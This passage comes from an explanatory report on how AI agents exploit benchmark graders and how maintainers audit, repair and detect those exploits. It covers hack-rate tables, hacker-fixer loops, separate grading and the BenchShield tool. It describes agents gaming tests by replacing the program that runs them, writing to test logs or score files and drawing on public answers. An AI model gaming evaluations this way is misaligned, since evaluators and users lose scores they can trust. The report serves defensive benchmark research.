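The shared environment ranks fourth by expected effect but first by worst case, while the strict tests fall from first to third. The lost results affect every task but never rank above third, so wide reach alone doesn't make a flaw important. The task that accepts anything comes last in both rankings, although BenchGuard could reasonably call it critical, since the task is fundamentally broken.

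Counting findings would have been a poor way to rank the flaws. It would have put the project history first and the shared environment a distant third, with three of the 380 findings.

If a newer model exploited the shared environment in more than 9% of its runs, that flaw would rank above the strict tests, so the auditor should recalculate the expected effects for each new model. The worst case changes less often because it doesn't depend on how models behave.

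Rating each flaw separately can also miss the effect of a combination, such as unneeded internet access and answers published online. Each such combination should have its own row in the table, with its own tests and estimate of use.

### Which ranking to use

The expected effect is the better guide for someone reading existing scores. A company choosing a model for ordinary programming, or a researcher correcting last year's leaderboard, wants to know how wrong the reported scores are. For them, an exploit that agents rarely used is a minor problem, and the 75 strict tests deserve attention first.

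Someone comparing two models needs to know how much each flaw is expected to change the difference between their scores. If one model copies from the project history in 20% of its runs and the other never does, the first model's score rises by 3.6 points relative to the second's. The lost results lower both scores by more than a point but shrink a two-point gap by only 0.04 points. The history flaw is therefore the most urgent for a close comparison, provided the strict tests affect both models equally.

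When a benchmark is used for training, its flaws should be ranked by their worst case. An exploit that appears in 0.5% of runs at first can become much more common, because training rewards every run in which it succeeds. Its frequency before training is a poor predictor of its frequency afterwards, so a flaw that could affect every task should rank first even if agents have rarely exploited it.

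When a benchmark awards prizes, its flaws should also be rated by their worst case. Contestants have a reason to search for exploits and can often read the grading code, and one dishonest winner is enough to spoil the result. An average over ordinary runs is almost useless for predicting what the most determined entrant will do.

Safety thresholds also need a worst-case ranking, but the more dangerous direction of error depends on what the benchmark tests. If a high score is supposed to show that a model behaves safely, the danger is a false pass, and the shared environment is the biggest concern. If the benchmark tests for a harmful skill, such as attacking computer systems, a score that is too low is the greater danger.

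Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a benchmark for a dangerous skill, and that this benchmark has the same strict tests as the invented one. A model that should score 52% would lose about 3.1 points and fall just under the threshold. An exploit could lead the company to add unnecessary safeguards, but the strict tests could leave a dangerous model without them. For this decision, the auditor should rank only the flaws that lower scores, and the strict tests come first because they could lower a score by as much as 15 points.

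## Does repairing the widest flaw first make a benchmark sound?

Repairing the widest flaw first rarely makes a benchmark sound by itself. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the ten benchmarks they had audited. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but a second audit found working exploits for every benchmark. On six benchmarks, the hack rate was still more than half its original level.

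### One round of repairs

For each benchmark, a coding agent received the working exploit and the list of flaws, and changed the benchmark's code to block them. Wang and colleagues then reran the old exploit and had BenchJack audit the repaired benchmark and build a new exploit.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed before | Tasks passed after | Hack rate after | What the repair left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
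| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 | 6.4% | Long replies could still match short answers |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 | 7.9% | Agents could pass impossible tasks without trying them |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 | 15.0% | Some checks ran in the agent's environment |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 | 23.4% | Submitted code could write to the test log |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 | 69.3% | Submitted code ran inside the grader |
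| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 | 80.0% | Submitted code could write to the test log |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 | 89.8% | The agent could replace test programs |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 | 94.6% | The agent could replace the program that runs the tests |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 | 98.7% | Public data revealed the answers |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 | 100% | The agent could write the score file |

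AgentBench did worse than its row suggests. The repair protected all 300 database tasks, and the 135 tasks in the second count are command-line tasks that the first exploit didn't affect. They were probably vulnerable from the start, in which case the original hack rate should have been about 48%, not 33%.

The FrontierSWE result comes from a less realistic test. The auditors couldn't obtain the official environments for most tasks and used minimal substitutes, so some grading scripts crashed before they reached the new protections. But Wang and colleagues also describe a way to bypass the protections when they did run, so the benchmark was probably still highly vulnerable.

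Wang and colleagues then put the four benchmarks whose hack rates had fallen most through three rounds of auditing and repair. The rate fell every time. OSWorld and WebArena reached zero, and AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro ended below 10%. The other six would probably have done worse, since these four were chosen for responding well to the first round. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, and its first audit of AgentBench had missed 135 tasks.

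A hack rate can also fall because a task has become impossible. In some OSWorld tasks, the expected answer came from the agent's own virtual computer, where the agent could alter it. The repaired grader scores these tasks zero whatever the agent does, which stops the cheating but also prevents an honest agent from passing. Similarly, the repaired SWE-bench Verified rejects any patch that changes certain configuration files, although a real fix might need to change one. Wang and colleagues' procedure had no step for testing honest solutions, so nobody knows how much credit honest agents lose because of these repairs.

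### Why a wide flaw comes back

In Terminal-Bench, the agent and the grader share an environment. The repaired harness put a random code before and after the real test output so that text printed anywhere else wouldn't count. But the agent could still replace the program that runs the tests, and anything the replacement printed would appear between the codes and count as test output.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. The repair banned several kinds of file that the testing program loads automatically. But the tests also have to load the project itself, which includes the agent's changes, so this code still ran alongside the tests and could write false results.

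By the one-fix test from the previous section, neither flaw was ever removed. The old and new exploits worked differently, but in Terminal-Bench separate grading would have blocked both. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

They conclude that the best predictor of whether a repair will last is whether the grader reads something produced outside the agent's control. This explains Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE well, but it isn't a complete rule. They list OSWorld and AgentBench both as having this separation and as failing for lack of it. The repaired MLE-bench kept its answers outside the agent's container, but the new exploit still passed 74 of 75 tasks because the answers could be worked out from public data.

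### Structural remedies and their costs

A harness with a separate grading environment waits for the agent to finish, copies only the expected output into a clean workspace and runs the tests there. Zeng and colleagues automated this for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They ran each task's reference solution, recorded which files it changed, and used that list as a first draft of what to copy. After the change, Claude Opus 5's success rate when attempting known exploits fell from 95% to 18%, while its honest pass rate barely moved, from 93% to 94%.

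The main drawback is that the tasks have to be converted. Zeng and colleagues tested only tasks that a weaker model could still solve after the conversion, and Houlamy and colleagues managed to convert only 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The list of files to copy also needs care. If it is too long, the agent can send tampered files into the clean workspace, and if it is too short, honest work fails because files it needs are missing.

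Zheng and colleagues analyzed the recorded exploits described earlier and found that some easier measures achieve part of the same effect. Hiding the grader's files until grading begins gave most of the benefit of a separate environment in stopping agents from seeing things they shouldn't. Running the agent without administrator rights removed about half of the exposure, counting both what agents could see and what they could change. Blocking internet access removed only 2%, but most of the cheating in these records was local. Blocking access would presumably matter much more on Cybench, where agents searched for published solutions.

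It is easy to hide an answer file that was left in the wrong folder, but hard to hide answers that are already public. MLE-bench's test data kept the row identifiers from the original competitions, so anyone with the original data could match rows to answers. Wang and colleagues write that a full repair needs a hidden test set with anonymous identifiers throughout. Cutting off internet access would help, but it stayed on after the repair because some agents use it to reach their language models.

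Strict parsing is the remedy that takes the least work. If the answer should be a list, the grader should read the agent's text as a list and reject anything else, without running it as code. This change stopped the takeover of OSWorld's grader and the original exploit in AgentBench. It doesn't suit NetArena, where the agent's answer is a program that has to run. A strict parser can also reject correct answers in an unexpected format, as the old MATH-Hard grader did.

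### Repairs that reject honest work

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* adds the check on honest solutions that Wang and colleagues' procedure lacked. Three language-model agents take turns:

- The hacker tries to pass a task without doing the work. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read the grader's code.
- The fixer studies a successful exploit and changes the grader or the task's environment to block it.
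- The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop ends when the hacker can't find another exploit, or after ten rounds.

The study accidentally showed that, without a proper solver, repairs can make a grader reject honest solutions. To save money on KernelBench, it checked each repair against one fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard way of loading custom code for graphics chips, although the task's instructions give it as an example, so it still passed when the fixer blocked this method along with the exploits. By the end, the grader rejected every honest solution from two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

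One extra repair solved the problem. After seeing an honest solution that had failed, the fixer relaxed two rules, which raised the pass rates to 98% and 92% without letting any of the test attacks through.

Zeng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, tested these checks. Their newer loop reviews each repair, replays saved honest solutions and has a solver attempt the task from scratch. With none of these checks, Claude Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench ended at 71% instead of 91%. A fresh attempt can catch errors that saved solutions miss. In one task, all 11 saved solutions passed after a repair, but the repair had left out a file that a new solution needed.

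### One shared grader or many different ones

In the *Hardening* study's loop, a fixer that finds a repair that isn't specific to its own task also adds it to a common store, where fixers working on other tasks can adopt it. The table shows results for attacks and honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs. The KernelBench results include the extra repair described above.

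| | KernelBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | The same for every task | Different tests for each task, with some shared code |
| Success of known exploits | 62% to 0% | 50% to 39% |
| Success of attacks without hints | 76% to 0% | 39% to 17% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 98% to 98% | 76% to 65% |

KernelBench was ideal for sharing repairs because all 100 tasks in the run used the same grader. A weakness in the grader's timer affected every task, and one repair protected them all. The study tested the finished grader on the first task. That grader contained 15 shared repairs from fixers working on 13 other tasks, and none from the fixer assigned to the first task.

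Sharing also spreads mistakes. One fixer noticed that a shared rule was blocking honest solutions and narrowed it. Two rounds later, the broad version had come back from the store and the grader was again rejecting everything. An over-strict rule in a shared grader is itself a flaw in every task, and it affects honest agents immediately.

On Terminal-Bench, many repairs help only one task. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. These tests caught agents that faked the result, but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method. For each such repair, the fixer must decide which solutions are acceptable, and the fall in honest passes suggests that the fixer often got this wrong.

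Wide flaws, like local ones, can be hard to repair. All eight known exploits in the Terminal-Bench test tampered with the environment that the agent and the grader share, so the fall from 50% to 39% mostly reflects a failure to repair a wide flaw. After all the repairs, at least one of the eight exploits still worked on 92% of the tasks.

The loop had tried to protect the grader inside an environment the agent controlled. In one variant, where the hacker couldn't read the grader's code, the known exploits even worked more often after the repairs (51%) than before (43%), excluding honest solutions. The extra grading code may have given the hacker more to interfere with.

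Zeng and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they ran their loop without separate grading, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 82% of its attempts with known exploits, compared with 5% when grading was separate. A wide flaw can be easy to repair if the maintainers change the right part of the design, even if it is very hard to repair by changing other parts.

The local flaws took longer to repair. When Opus 5 could see the grader's code, it succeeded in 96% of its attempts after separation alone. This fell to 77% after two rounds of the loop, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. Collecting up to 15 exploits and repairing them all at once, with the same checks on honest solutions, left the rate at 83%. Repairing and searching again works better because some weaknesses appear only after easier exploits are blocked.

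KernelBench's 0% came from a test in which the attackers couldn't see the grader's code. In Zeng and colleagues' later work on 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 could see the code, and 81% of its attempts succeeded even after both separation and the loop. A repaired benchmark may be sound enough for ordinary evaluation but still unsafe where contestants can read the grading code.

Automated repair is fairly cheap. The *Hardening* study spent about $5,000 on language models for all its repairs and tests. But some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the container.

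### Checking whether a run used a remaining flaw

Maintainers who can't remove every flaw can still try to find out which runs used one. BenchShield, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, is designed to do this. It treats an evaluation as a fixed sequence of setup, the agent's work, grading, recording the score and releasing the logs, and applies rules along the way. For example, the agent must not see hidden answers, and a crash during grading must count as a failure.

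BenchShield first searches a task's files for ways to break these rules. In the comparison described earlier, this search did better than BenchJack's scan on all three benchmarks. It found every link in 77% of the known exploits on Terminal-Bench 3, 88% on SkillsBench and 100% on ClawsBench.

During a run, BenchShield also records events that an agent's transcript leaves out, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. It then gives the run one of four verdicts: no problem found, a flaw was open but the agent didn't use it, the agent used or tried to use a flaw, or the evidence is inconclusive.

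Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 144 runs, some honest and some repeating known exploits. It produced a verdict for 126 of them, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It never classed an exploit as clean, but it classed two exploits as honest runs on flawed tasks and three honest runs as cheating. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

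The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, so checking every run on a 500-task benchmark would cost thousands of dollars per model. A simpler version that uses only the recorded events needs no language model and takes less than two minutes per run. Maintainers also have to convert their tasks to the software BenchShield runs on.

BenchShield can't determine by rules alone whether permitted work fulfills the task's purpose. For example, an agent may copy an answer from the web and still submit the right file in the right way. BenchShield uses language models to judge such work, but their judgments can't change the recorded facts.

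### What happens to old scores

Every repair creates a new version of the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues argue that maintainers should treat these versions like software releases, with a version number, a digital fingerprint for each task and a public record of changes. The fingerprints let an evaluator see which tasks differ between versions and which old results still apply.

| What the repair changes | Old results that still apply | What evaluators have to do |
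|---|---|---|
| One task's tests | Those on all other tasks | Regrade saved work on that task |
| One task's instructions or environment | Those on all other tasks | Rerun that task |
| Shared grading code | None, until checked | Regrade all saved work |
| What agents can access, or their time limit, on every task | None | Rerun everything |

Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and left the other 61 unchanged. An evaluator could therefore update an agent's score by rerunning only the repaired tasks, which make up 31% of the benchmark. Reusing the old results on the unchanged tasks also keeps random variation on those tasks out of the comparison between versions. But this works only if the model, its tools and its resource limits have not changed.

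Regrading saved work takes even less effort, but it is valid only if the repair wouldn't have changed what the agent did. The *Hardening* study could grade the same saved attacks with each successive version of KernelBench's grader because the attackers had never seen the grader or received a verdict from it. If an agent can test its work against the grader and try again, a different grader might lead it to submit something else. Evaluators also need to have saved everything the grader checks, which in Terminal-Bench can be the state of a whole machine. Zheng and colleagues can similarly update BenchShield's rule-based verdicts by applying a new version of the rules to the stored record of a run.

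A local repair also limits how wrong an old score can be. If maintainers change five tasks out of 500, the repair can move an agent's score by at most one percentage point, so readers can still roughly compare old and new results. A repair to every task sets no such limit. Suppose an older model scored 80% before an all-task flaw was repaired, and a newer one scores 75% afterward. If the older model never used the flaw, it is the better model. If it used the flaw in half its runs and the exploit always worked, the earlier formula puts its honest pass rate at 60%, well below the newer model's. Readers can't tell these cases apart without records of the old runs.

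Converting old scores with a formula doesn't solve this. For the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions of Terminal-Bench, the best straight-line conversion multiplies the old score by 1.04 and adds 2.1 points, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above what that formula predicts. An exploit that works on every task would probably make conversion even less reliable, because models differ so much in how often they cheat.

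Maintainers have good reason to finish several rounds of auditing and repair before they release a new version. If they publish each all-task repair separately, they may have to rerun every model each time, and Wang and colleagues' second audit suggests that the first repair will usually be followed by others.
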